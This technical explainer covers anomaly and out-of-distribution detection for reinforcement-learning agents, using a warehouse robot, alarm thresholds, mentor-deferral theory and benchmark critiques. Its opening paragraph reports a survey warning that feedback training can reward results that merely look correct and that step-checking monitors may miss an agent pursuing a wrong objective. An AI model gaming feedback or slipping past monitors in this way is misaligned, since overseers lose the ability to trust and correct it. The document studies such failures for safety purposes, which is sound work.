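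There is less evidence for agents built on language models. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns that training on human feedback may reward results for looking correct, and that a small difference between the intended and the learned goal can affect many later actions in a long task. Developers can train a second model to check each step of the agent's reasoning. According to the survey, there is good evidence for this method in mathematics, but that evidence does not show that the checks detect an agent that takes sensible steps towards the wrong objective.

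### The five warehouse events compared

Event E, the new delivery bay, can be a case of goal misgeneralisation. Suppose each parcel has a label that names its bay, and every label in training named the same bay. The robot may have learned to drive to that bay instead of reading the label. If it has, and the old bay is now closed because people are working there, the robot will still navigate competently but will carry its load in among them.

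The table gives the verdicts of the four criteria, based on the complete training log, floor cells as states, a minimum of 10 visits for a known cell, a density threshold of 0.1% and a separate slip rate for each cell. Where another reasonable choice would change a verdict, the table also gives the alternative verdict.

| Event | Novelty | Density | Epistemic | Transition | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
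| A: repainted cell | Known, but unknown if colour is part of the state | Known, but may be unknown in camera images | Known, but may be unknown if all training floors were grey | Known, but may be unknown if the detector predicts images | None |
| B: ramp | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but known if the whole floor shares one slip rate | Known if the detector predicts the motion correctly | A fall, if the ramp has a loose plate |
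| C: wet cell | Known | Known | Known | Unknown, but only after a slip | A dropped load |
| D: dock edge | Known, but may be unknown in a log of the finished policy | Known, but may be unknown in a log of the finished policy | Known | Known | A fall from the dock |
| E: new bay | Known | Known | Known | Known | Delivery to the wrong bay, or a collision there |

A monitor that raises an alarm whenever any of the four criteria classifies a situation as unknown would detect the ramp, and the wet cell once the robot has slipped. Under the stated assumptions, it would still miss the dock edge and the new bay, because all four criteria classify them as known. If it used camera images, it could also stop the robot at the harmless paint. Lowering the thresholds would mostly add unnecessary alarms like that one, because the robot has ample experience of the dock edge and of the route to the old bay.

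Both missed events are easier to handle outside the monitor. The designers knew about the dock edge when they attached a penalty to it, so it is a known hazard under ISO 21448. They can put up a barrier or forbid the robot to drive within a metre of the edge, and neither measure requires a definition of the unknown. The warehouse managers moved the bay, so they know about the change. They need a robot that takes its destination as an input and has trained with enough different destinations to learn to use that input.

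## Setting the alarm threshold and the agent's response

A detector's score only ranks situations by familiarity, so someone must choose a threshold to define which ones are unknown. For example, if the score is the standard deviation of the estimated slip rate, the same log and formula make the ramp (event B) unknown at a threshold of 0.05 and known at 0.2.

To choose a threshold well, engineers would need scores from both known and unknown situations. But they are assumed to have no representative set of unknown situations, since they could train the agent on it if they did. They therefore usually set the threshold on normal data, so that only a small share of normal scores exceeds it. This controls the false-alarm rate but does not show how many unknown situations the detector will find.

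### False alarms per step and per episode

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but a detector makes a decision at every step. If an episode has 200 steps and false alarms at different steps are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87.$$

In practice, neighbouring steps have similar scores, so false alarms tend to cluster, and fewer episodes contain one than if scores were independent. If scores stayed constant for 10 steps at a time, an episode would have only 20 independent chances of a false alarm, and 18% of episodes would have at least one. If the score never changed within an episode, only 1% of episodes would have any. The average number of false-alarm steps per episode is 2 in all these cases, so the rate per step does not determine how often the robot gets interrupted.

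If steps are independent, a false-alarm rate of 1% per 200-step episode requires a rate of about 1 in 20,000 per step. A recording of 10,000 normal steps is too short to set the alarm threshold reliably for that rate, because it would contain only half a false alarm on average.

If danger is rare, most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate per episode is low. Suppose that one episode in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a detector raises an alarm in 65% of dangerous episodes and 5% of the others. Out of 100,000 episodes, 100 are dangerous. The detector raises an alarm in 65 of these and in 4,995 of the harmless ones, so about 1.3% of alarms are correct. Detecting every dangerous episode would raise this only to 2.0%, whereas reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, with detection still at 65%, would raise it to 39%.

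Whether 1.3% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If stopping always prevents the accident, stopping at every alarm is worthwhile when an accident is more than 78 times as bad as a stop. That could easily be true of an injured worker but not of a dented parcel. The calculation also assumes that people keep responding to alarms that are nearly always false.

### Conformal calibration

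Conformal calibration is a way to set a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. Collect $n$ scores from normal operation, choose a rate $\alpha$, and use as the threshold the calibration score at position

$$\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

in ascending order, raising an alarm only for scores above it. With 99 scores and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 95th smallest. A new normal score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, and only the top five lead to an alarm, so the false-alarm rate is 5%.

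This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the detector. The scores must be exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely. Successive steps of an episode are not exchangeable, but engineers can use one score per episode, such as the highest, if the episodes are independent and conditions stay the same. A false-alarm rate of 1% per episode then needs at least 99 normal episodes. With exactly 99, the threshold is the highest score, so a single odd episode determines it.

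The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a higher false-alarm rate. It also covers only normal data, so random scores would satisfy it even though they can't distinguish unknown situations from normal ones.

### A guaranteed detection rate

Prashant and colleagues instead set the threshold to control the detection rate. They sort the reconstruction errors of their detector's five networks on normal transitions and take the value a fraction $\delta$ of the way up from the smallest. With this threshold, they claim, the detector, COTD, is guaranteed to find unknown transitions at a rate of $1-\delta$.

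With $\delta = 0.05$, the guaranteed rate is 95%. But the calibration errors all come from normal transitions, so the calibration shows only that 95% of *normal* errors reach the threshold. To extend this to unknown transitions, Prashant and colleagues must assume, without saying so, that unknown transitions are at least as likely as normal ones to produce errors that large. This will often be true, but a frozen sensor that keeps repeating an ordinary reading might be easier to reconstruct than normal movement.

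This also makes the false-alarm rate very high. A detector with one network would raise an alarm on 95% of normal steps. COTD raises one only if all five networks' errors reach the threshold, which reduces the rate to 77% if the errors are independent and leaves it at 95% if they always reach the threshold together. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate raises the false-alarm rate, and they use several networks to reduce it.

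Requiring all five networks to flag a transition also weakens the guarantee. Even if the assumption about errors holds for each network, each may miss 5% of unknown transitions. In the worst case, they miss different ones and the detection rate falls to 75%.

An alarm that sounded at random on 95% of steps would also detect 95% of unknown transitions. Choosing $\delta = 0.99$ limits false alarms to 1% of normal steps but reduces the guaranteed detection rate to at most 1%. COTD's AUROC results suggest that it may detect a much larger share of unknown transitions in practice, but the calibration does not guarantee this.

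### Adding up weak evidence

A threshold on single steps misses a fault that raises every score slightly. A cumulative sum can detect such a fault by adding up the excess over time. DEXTER+C, which Nasvytis and colleagues built on their time-series detector DEXTER, updates its sum as follows:

$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + A_t - \bar{A}\big).$$

Here $A_t$ is the score at step $t$ and $\bar{A}$ is the average score in normal operation. The sum starts at zero, and the detector raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If $\bar{A}$ is 0.5 and $\tau$ is 2, a fault that raises every score to 0.6 adds 0.1 to the sum at each step and causes an alarm after about 20 steps, even if individual normal scores often reach 0.6. Resetting negative sums to zero prevents a long quiet period from delaying the alarm.

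Nasvytis and colleagues set $\tau$ by computing the highest sum in each of a set of normal episodes and choosing a value that only 1% of these maxima exceed. This gives a false-alarm rate per episode and allows for dependence between steps. As printed, the calibration procedure leaves out the reset. If the scores in a short episode lie 2 below, 1 below, 2 above and 1 above the average, the highest sum is 3 with the reset and 0 without it. A threshold calibrated without the reset is therefore too low for a detector that uses it. For long episodes with independent scores, this would raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to roughly 2%.

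The researchers added the same kind of sum to PEDM, the detector based on next-state prediction, and called the result PEDM+C. The table gives the average number of steps before an alarm. Episodes without an alarm count as the maximum length, about 200 steps.

| Test | PEDM+C | DEXTER+C |
|---|---|---|
| Pure noise, one-step correlation | 200.0 | 19.8 |
| Pure noise, two-step correlation | 200.0 | 28.0 |
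| CartPole, five minor disturbances | 76.3 to 200.0 | 42.1 to 48.2 |
| CartPole, five severe disturbances | 1.1 to 2.9 | 50.4 to 200.0 |
| Reacher, five minor disturbances | 199.3 to 200.8 | 44.0 to 53.7 |
| Reacher, five severe disturbances | 52.7 to 201.0 | 52.1 to 129.9 |

Nasvytis and colleagues conclude that DEXTER+C is generally better for minor disturbances and PEDM+C for severe ones. The conclusion about severe disturbances holds only for CartPole. On Reacher, PEDM+C was faster for only one severe disturbance, noise on the actions, which it detected in 52.7 steps against 129.9 for DEXTER+C. For the other four it took at least 192 steps, so it must have missed the disturbance in most episodes, although PEDM had an AUROC of 0.95 or more on three of them. The AUROC depends only on how scores rank, not on where the threshold is set, and a few normal episodes with unusually large sums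 may have pushed the threshold too high.

DEXTER+C's detection times are also odd, because they are nearly the same for all ten minor disturbances and longer for the severe version in eight of the ten pairs. The upward drift in scores that may have affected DEXTER's AUROC could explain this too. The results don't include the false-alarm rates for undisturbed test episodes that would rule it out.

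### When stopping is unsafe

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop. At the foot of the ramp, stopping only delays the robot. But if the robot is 4 metres up a 10% slope and has no parking brake, a fallback that switches off the motors will let it roll back with its load on board. It will reach the bottom at 2.8 metres per second, ignoring friction. On the wet floor (event C), the wheels have just lost the grip they need to brake hard.

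Nasvytis and colleagues mention parking a self-driving car at the side of the road as a possible response. This avoids blocking a lane, but the car must still find a gap in the traffic and steer through it. If a faulty camera set off the alarm, the car cannot safely rely on that camera to pull over.

The same problem affects a simple safe controller, such as the hand-written baseline that García and Fernández used. Its designers have shown that it is safe in some range of conditions, but the situation that caused the alarm may be outside that range. For example, a controller tested only on dry floors may not be safe on wet ones. Engineers therefore need to test the fallback from the states in which alarms actually occur, including states halfway through a movement.

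An agent that can ask someone for help doesn't need a response prepared in advance, provided the helper can answer in time. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach during training. The agent learns to detect and avoid irreversible states, such as a robot arm having pushed an object off the table, and asks for help if it enters one anyway. In simulated control tasks, it needed less experience and fewer interventions than existing methods. At deployment, the agent may have to ask before it enters such a state, because a person can put an object back on the table but can't undo an injury.

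### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Some theorists have tried to prove that an agent can avoid disaster by deferring to a mentor, a person or trusted program that can choose actions for it. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an ideal agent with a prior over a countable set of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the entire history. It also has a prior over possible mentor policies. At every step it does the following:

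1. Update the plausibility of each world-model from the history so far.
2. Take the most plausible models until together they hold more than a share $\beta$ of the total plausibility.
3. Find the policy with the best worst-case expected reward across these models, and call its worst-case value $Y$.
4. Draw one world-model and one mentor policy at random according to their plausibility, and compute the value $X$ of following that policy in that world.
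5. Let the mentor choose the action if $X$ exceeds $Y$ plus a random positive amount, or if $Y$ is zero. Otherwise follow the pessimistic policy.

With a higher $\beta$, the agent takes more models into account and so becomes more cautious. Cohen and Hutter prove that its policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of it deferring to the mentor falls to zero.

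Their safety theorem concerns unprecedented events. An event $E$ is unprecedented if it has never happened in the agent's history, and the designers don't need to know what it is. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, except through an action the mentor chose, is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior plausibility of the true world-model $\mu$. The product $c_E\,w(\mu)$ is the prior plausibility of a second model, which is identical to the true one until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until $E$ happens, both models fit the data equally well, so no observation can rule the second one out. If the second model is plausible enough for the agent to consider, any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses a different action or defers.

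Suppose the second model has a prior plausibility of 0.001. Then $\beta$ must be 0.99995 for the theorem to guarantee a 95% chance of avoiding $E$. With $\beta = 0.95$, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time before the agent takes over, which can make the true model much more plausible.

The definition needs no measure of distance, but the prior similarly determines how cautious the agent is about each new event. Every step creates a history that has never occurred, so an agent that avoided everything unprecedented could not act. The bound applies to one event at a time and is useless for events whose second model is very implausible. With a prior that favours simple models, the agent is most cautious about new events that are simple to describe, including harmless ones such as carrying a blue parcel for the first time.

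The theorem does not protect against events that have already happened. If the training log counts as history, the robot has already been to the dock edge (event D) 500 times, so the theorem does not apply, although the agent may still avoid the edge because of the penalties. The theorem can also hold even when an accident happens. Let $E$ be the event of acting after a first slip on the wet cell. Once the robot has slipped, any action would complete $E$, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent defers to the mentor, which satisfies the theorem even though the load has already fallen.

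Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the candidates, that true rewards stay above some positive minimum, and that a program can recognise $E$ within the limits set for the world-models. The agent is intractable to compute in general. The performance results hold only in the long run, with no bound on how long that takes.

### Asking when no similar case exists

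*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses distance instead of the Bayesian prior. At each of $T$ steps, the agent receives an input $x_t$ and either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the chance that action $y$ on input $x$ avoids catastrophe (irreparable harm) at step $t$. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on all $T$ steps, and the agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own. If the mentor's chance is 0.99 and the agent's is 0.95, the regret is 0.04.

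The agent never observes payoffs, so it can only learn from the mentor's actions. To let it use an answer in more than one place, Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \leq L\,\|x-x'\|,$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $L$ is a constant. The mentor's action for a similar input $x'$ is then nearly as safe in $x$ as the right one.

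This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, disaster is almost certain even with a perfect mentor. Their proof divides the inputs into many sections, each with its own correct action, and makes the number of sections grow faster than the number of questions. With 1,000 sections and $L=1$, a wrong action carries an average risk of only 0.025%. An agent that guesses wrongly half the time would have a 29% chance of surviving 10,000 steps, but only about a 4-in-a-million chance of surviving 100,000.

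The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a class that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn, with a finite dimension $d$ in one of two standard senses. In one of the two cases, the inputs must also come from distributions that are not too concentrated, which a parameter $\sigma$ measures. The algorithm combines two reasons to ask:

1. With a fixed probability, ask at random. Use the answer to give more weight to the candidate policies that agree with the mentor.
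2. Otherwise, pick a candidate policy according to the weights and see which action it proposes. Ask if the current input is farther than a set radius from every stored input for which the mentor chose that action, and store the answer.

An input is therefore unfamiliar relative to a proposed action. A junction can be familiar for driving straight on and unfamiliar for turning left, as in R-max. For inputs with $n$ dimensions and a suitable radius, the expected regret is at most of order

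$$\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T,$$

and the expected number of questions is at most of order

$$T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\log T + D^n\right),$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between two inputs. As $T$ grows, the total regret and the share of steps with a question both fall to zero.

They fall slowly. In a run of a million steps with two-dimensional inputs, the algorithm asks the mentor at random on 25% of steps and uses a radius of 0.004. With 25 measurements as input, as in the robot-arm experiment, it asks at random on 87% of steps. Halving the factor $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ requires a run 32 times as long with two dimensions and about $2 \times 10^{15}$ times as long with 25. The result shows that safe learning from a mentor is possible in principle, but it gives no useful schedule for a real robot.

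This approach also does not help on the wet floor. The input is the same as on a dry day, so its distance to a stored case may be zero, which gives the robot no reason to ask the mentor. The theory assumes that the mentor's action depends only on the input, and a mentor who can see the water violates this assumption. A mentor who sees only the camera image would drive on too, so the regret would be zero even though the load still falls.

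Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also collect high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for this case, with infinitely many possible states and no resets. The algorithm's regret and number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps. This guarantee is weaker than the earlier one, because the average regret per step approaches zero but the total may keep growing.

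### Experiments on when to ask

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested several rules for when an agent should ask for help in CoinRun, the game where agents learn to run right instead of getting the coin. The researchers trained one agent with the coin always at the right-hand end and a second, the expert, with coins in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with the coin somewhere other than the right-hand end. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its action for that step.

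Five rules had the agent ask for help when it was uncertain about its next action, for example when its most likely action had a low probability. All five improved on playing without help, even when the agent asked rarely. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it encountered the coin.

Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds at percentiles of the scores from training levels. A threshold that flagged $p$% of training steps also flagged close to $p$% of steps in the changed levels. By this measure, the agent was about as uncertain in the changed game as in the original, so the rules could differ from random asking only in the timing of requests.

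An agent that asked at random, with a fixed probability at every step, clearly outperformed the five uncertainty rules at the same rate of asking. It roughly matched two detectors that scored how unusual the image was, or how unusual the agent's internal representation of it was. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random questions helped because they came throughout the level, including before the agent reached the coin.

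To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two further policies on the changed levels to decide when to ask. Both did far better than every other rule, and better than the expert alone. The policy that received the raw image asked on 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and never without it. The one that received the first agent's internal representation asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and 13.4% without it, often near ledges. They infer that the first agent had not learned to represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, since the second policy may have failed to use information that was there, but it fits the agent's habit of running past the coin.

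The same four researchers tested rules for asking for help beyond this one game in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduces YRC-Bench, which has 19 environments consisting of grid puzzles, video games and robot manipulation tasks. The researchers compared 23 methods and evaluated more than 2,600 policies for deciding, at each step, whether the agent or an expert acts. For each step the expert takes, a fraction $\alpha$ of the average reward per step is subtracted from the return, so handing over the whole task earns about half the expert's return at $\alpha = 0.5$ and nothing at $\alpha = 1$. The overall score combines results for several values of $\alpha$.

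The agent has no access to the expert or the changed environments during training, so Danesh and colleagues set thresholds in a simulation of deployment. They trained a deliberately weak agent on a few tasks and used the fully trained agent as its expert. Methods tuned this way came first in 14 of the 19 environments. However, the researchers excluded environments where they could not make the weak agent's performance resemble the real agent's at deployment. Checking this required knowing how well the real agent would do there, so the result shows what is possible with some advance knowledge of the change.

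No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random with a tuned probability was among the strongest. Rules based on the agent's action probabilities, or the raw outputs behind them, significantly outperformed a learned OOD detector in 10 of 19 environments. Tuning the thresholds in the real deployment environment made little difference in most cases. A more flexible policy for asking, trained in that environment with the expert, substantially improved results in 10 of the 19, so most of the shortfall came from using rules that compare one score with one threshold. The experts were also programs that always answered for a fixed penalty, whereas a warehouse worker may be busy.

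Random questions don't depend on the agent noticing anything, which helps explain these results. In event E, all four criteria classify the route to the old delivery bay as known. A robot that asks at random on 10% of steps still has a 99.5% chance of asking at least once on a 50-step drive. One corrected step may not be enough, though, because the robot could turn back towards the old bay on the next step. The mentor would have to keep control until the parcel arrives or be able to give the robot a new destination.

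## Testing whether a definition works

An AUROC depends on which test steps the benchmark's designers label as unknown. These labels amount to a definition of the unknown, even if the designers never state one, and a detector built on a different definition loses points wherever the two disagree. For example, the labels in the pure-noise test by Nasvytis and colleagues count noise with two-step correlation as unknown, but the transition criterion does not.

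### What different benchmarks label as unknown

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro label whole environments. In CartPole and a pendulum task, they changed physical parameters such as gravity or the length of the pole by factors of up to 10 and 20 respectively. In the video game Pong, they corrupted the images with noise, blur or coarse pixels. Every step in an altered version counts as unknown. However, they tested detectors only on versions where the trained agent failed, so in effect they defined the unknown as an alteration that the agent can't handle. This is more relevant to safety than counting every alteration, but it removes all harmless changes from the test. A detector that raises an alarm at any change can therefore get a perfect score, even though it would stop the warehouse robot at the fresh paint (event A).

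Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, label individual steps. Each run starts normally, a fault begins at a random step, and every step from then on counts as unknown. They use eight faults in each of seven simulated environments. Four affect the sensors: noise, readings stuck at zero, readings multiplied by a constant, and a slow drift. The other four change the dynamics: wind from the left, wind from the right, different gravity, and alterations to the agent's own body or engines. They leave out faults that quickly make the agent fall or crash, because these are trivial to detect and leave no time for a warning. A change that makes the pole fall at once could therefore be a test case for Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro but not for Danesh and Fern.

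Danesh and Fern also measured how much each fault reduced the agent's return. In LunarLander, the spacecraft simulation, noisy sensors lowered the average return from 213.5 to 185.8 and altered engines lowered it to 81.0, but both faults are labeled the same way.

Labels that change at a single step are a poor fit for slow faults. OOD-RL-Bench, the test suite by Mittag and colleagues, starts each fault at step 166 of 500. One of its faults gradually enlarges every movement over 200 steps. At a severity of 0.8, movements end up 120% larger than normal, but ten steps after the fault starts they are only 6% larger. The test suite already labels these early steps as unknown, so a detector loses points for ignoring a change this small, even if the agent can easily cope with it.

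### Faults that the tester already knows

Somebody has to describe a fault before a simulator can produce it, so no fault in a benchmark is unknown to the tester. Once the benchmark is public, researchers can also adjust their detectors, deliberately or not, until the detectors catch the faults it contains. Mittag and colleagues warn of this in their later study of transition detectors, and recommend testing on held-out families of faults, meaning kinds of fault that nobody used while developing the detector. Engineers in the warehouse could develop a monitor using dusty lenses and worn wheels, then test it on a wet floor.

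A good result would show that the monitor works on more than lens and wheel faults. It would not show that the monitor can find faults nobody has imagined, because someone had to think of the wet floor to include it in the test. The number of families also limits what such a test can establish. If a detector succeeds on nine held-out families, and those nine are a random sample of all possible families, the detector could still fail on as many as 28% of families, at 95% confidence. More runs with the same nine would not reduce that figure. In practice the sample is not random, since people choose faults that they can imagine and simulate.

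The results for DEEDEE, the detector that computes two numbers per window, raise a related doubt about how varied the standard tests are. DEEDEE matched or beat more elaborate detectors on these tests with about one six-hundredth of the computation. Aljaafari and colleagues take this as a sign that many kinds of anomaly show up in a few simple statistics. That may be true of anomalies in general, but DEEDEE would do equally well if benchmark designers had mostly chosen faults that shift the readings or make them more erratic. Results on the existing tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

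### Comparing the same moment in two runs

Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on nine faults in OOD-RL-Bench, using one trained LunarLander policy and 20 faulty runs per fault. They also changed where the known steps come from. In Danesh and Fern's benchmark, the known steps come from the same run, before the fault, so the AUROC can partly reflect how scores usually drift during a run.

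Matched-time comparison instead takes the known steps from a second run, with the same random seed and no fault, at the same step numbers. In this invented example, a detector's score rises by 1 at every step of a normal run, and a fault begins at step 4:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without a fault | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Score with a fault that has no effect | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
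| Score with a fault that adds 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

If we compare steps 4 to 6 with steps 1 to 3 of the same run, both faults give an AUROC of 1, including the one that has no effect. If we compare them with steps 4 to 6 of the normal run and count ties as half, the fault with no effect gives 0.5 and the other gives 0.94. (The second figure is not 1 because the calculation pools the steps, so the faulty score at step 4 ties with the normal score at step 6. An alarm with a fixed threshold would have the same difficulty.)

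The detector with the largest drop in AUROC estimates how quickly similar stretches of a run move apart, an idea from chaos theory called Lyapunov divergence. Its average fell from 0.901 within runs to 0.539 with matched times. The AUROC of PEDM, which predicts the next state, fell less, from 0.935 to 0.874. To check the cause, Mittag and colleagues labelled fault-free runs as if a fault had begun at step 166. The Lyapunov detector scored 0.812 on these runs, so its scores tended to rise over time even without a fault. A detector based on kernel density scored 0.376 on the same runs, so its scores tended to fall over time, and a comparison within runs would underrate it.

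A matched run without the fault is only possible in a simulator, because a robot in a real warehouse can't repeat the same run without the fault. The comparison therefore measures how well a detector ranks steps, and its alarms need a separate test. If the fault acts during the run, the two runs also diverge, so later scores partly depend on the states the spacecraft reached because of the fault.

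### Different winners for different faults

No detector was best on all nine faults. The table lists the best one for each, with its matched-time AUROC and the average number of steps it took to raise an alarm. A run without an alarm counts as 334 steps, the number remaining after the fault begins.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
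| Readings randomly set to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Some readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Regime switch: readings jump and spread out | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Stuck engine command | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Scaled dynamics: larger movements | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Movements that gradually grow larger | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |
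| Delayed readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Larger movements only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |

The regime switch moves the readings to values that are rare in the training data. This is close to how the density criterion defines an unknown situation, so it is unsurprising that a density detector finds the switch. Delayed readings all have ordinary values, and no detector scored above 0.70 on them.

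The density detector also came first on the stuck engine, but Mittag and colleagues caution that it reacted to the unusual states the spacecraft reached as a result and did not identify the engine as the cause. The log contains the action the policy chose, which may differ from what the engine did, so PEDM also had to detect the fault from its effects.

PEDM had the highest average over all nine faults, 0.874 compared with 0.839 for time-series features, but this ranking depends on which faults are included. On the five faults where PEDM did not score highest, the published figures imply averages of about 0.95 for PEDM and 0.97 for time-series features, so a benchmark with only those five would have ranked time-series features above PEDM.

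PEDM was also the slowest detector to raise an alarm, at 272 steps on average, because Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score in a set of normal data. Faulty steps often scored above typical normal ones but below that maximum. On scaled dynamics, time-series features had an AUROC of 0.899, slightly lower than PEDM's, but raised the alarm after 27 steps, compared with 297 for PEDM. An operator who needs time to react would probably prefer time-series features if their false-alarm rate is acceptable.

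### Ten policies in each of six environments

Results from one trained policy may not hold for another, and repeated trials can differ widely. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro tested DropConnect, a variant of dropout that switches off connections instead of units, on CartPole with eight times normal gravity. Over five trials, the AUROC ranged from 0.693 to 0.992, with a mean of 0.824, but their main table gives only the best trial.

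Mittag and colleagues addressed this in their later study. They trained ten policies in each of six environments: LunarLander, three simulated walking or running robots, a two-link pendulum and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. They fitted every detector separately to each policy and treated each policy as one observation, because runs of the same policy are too alike to be independent evidence.

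Their own detector, ACTI (Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility), had the highest average AUROC of the fifteen they tested, 0.958, with a 95% interval from 0.953 to 0.963. It works as follows:

1. Train one network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and another to predict the current state from the next state and the action.
2. At each step, compute how much better the forward prediction fits than the backward one.
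3. Measure how far this difference is from its normal value at that point in a run.
4. Average the result over the last 20 steps.

A version with only the forward network did about as well on AUROC and raised its alarms 2.2 steps earlier, so comparing the two directions brought no benefit. At medium severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of using one added 0.040 to the AUROC, and adjusting for the point in the run added 0.009. Comparing the directions was Mittag and colleagues' original idea, and they would have credited it with the high score if they hadn't tested the forward network alone. They recommend the forward version.

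Their checks also showed that comparisons within runs can mislead. When they labelled fault-free runs as if a fault had occurred, eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM and ACTI itself, separated the "faulty" steps from the earlier ones. In a pilot with one policy and comparisons within runs, detectors that took the agent's actions into account seemed to gain 0.09 in AUROC. With matched times and ten policies per environment, the gain was 0.010. Both the comparison and the number of policies changed, so drift may not explain the whole difference.

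PEDM now needed only 12.5 steps to raise an alarm. Mittag and colleagues had set its threshold so that about 5% of normal steps exceeded it, or roughly 50 false-alarm steps in a normal run of 1,000. They had also left the four faults that PEDM was slowest to detect out of the main comparison. But even on the other five, its average delay in OOD-RL-Bench works out at about 233 steps, so the lower threshold is probably the main reason for the improvement.

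### Severity measured by change, not harm

A benchmark designer can make a detector look better by choosing faults at the strength it detects best. Stronger faults are not always easier to detect, either. In Pong, coarser pixels lowered the average AUROC of Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's ensemble from 0.823 to 0.634. Mittag and colleagues therefore fixed the severity of every fault before they tested any detector:

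1. Run one pilot policy with each fault at a range of settings, from 20 starting points.
2. Measure how much each setting changes the data, for example by the difference between the states in the faulty run and those in a fault-free run.
3. Choose five levels, at about 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest change that the fault can produce in that environment.
4. Exclude the fault from that environment if the procedure does not give five distinct levels, or if stronger settings have clearly smaller effects.

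Mittag and colleagues also excluded some combinations for other reasons, such as numerical instability. Of the 54 combinations of fault and environment, 39 passed, but only four faults passed in all six environments: noisy readings, readings set to zero, the regime switch and the stuck actuator. They had planned to require six such faults, and lowered the number to four after this result but before testing any detector.

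The AUROC of 0.958 covers only these four faults. It excludes all four faults on which PEDM had been the best detector in OOD-RL-Bench, and on LunarLander PEDM now scored lower than time-series features (0.885 against 0.913). Delayed readings passed in only two environments, where ACTI scored about 0.68 and the best detectors scored 0.733 and 0.720. The procedure is fair to the detectors, but it left out some of the hardest faults.

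None of the severity levels measures harm. Three of the four faults could not have caused any, because Mittag and colleagues added them to recordings of runs that the policy had already completed with correct readings. They applied the fourth, a stuck actuator, during the run, but do not report how it affected return or how often it led to a crash. The levels also cannot be compared between faults, because 60% of the largest possible noise may have very different consequences from 60% of the largest possible actuator fault.

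In the warehouse, a severity scale based on changes in the camera image would rate the fresh paint (event A) high and the wet cell (event C) zero until the robot slips. Danesh and Fern measured the return, which would be a better guide, but a lower average return could mean either slower deliveries or a few serious accidents. Haider and colleagues counted accidents that stopping the arm would have prevented, though only for one task and one policy.

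### Questions to ask about a claimed result

Suppose a supplier claims that its detector recognises unknown situations in warehouses with an AUROC of 0.95. A buyer would need answers to six questions:

1. Whose labels define the unknown? If every step on fresh paint counts as unknown, the detector earned part of its score with alarms about something harmless. If the test did not include a moved delivery bay, the figure says nothing about event E.
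2. Which data represents the known? A detector fitted to an older policy may flag the new policy's normal routes. If the known steps all come from the start of the faulty runs, drift may have raised the score.
3. Which threshold will the detector use? If the scores of known and unknown steps follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 means that a threshold with 1% false alarms per step finds 50% of unknown steps. With 0.1% false alarms, it finds only 22%.
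4. How early does the alarm come? The relevant deadline is the last step at which the fallback still works. An average delay is misleading if it leaves out the runs without an alarm.
5. How many separately trained policies did the supplier test? Repeated trials may reuse the same networks. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's ensemble scored exactly 0.823 in all five trials with one level of pixelation, which suggests that theirs did.
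6. Did anyone measure harm? The buyer needs the number of dropped loads and collisions with the monitor and without it, including any that happened because the robot stopped.
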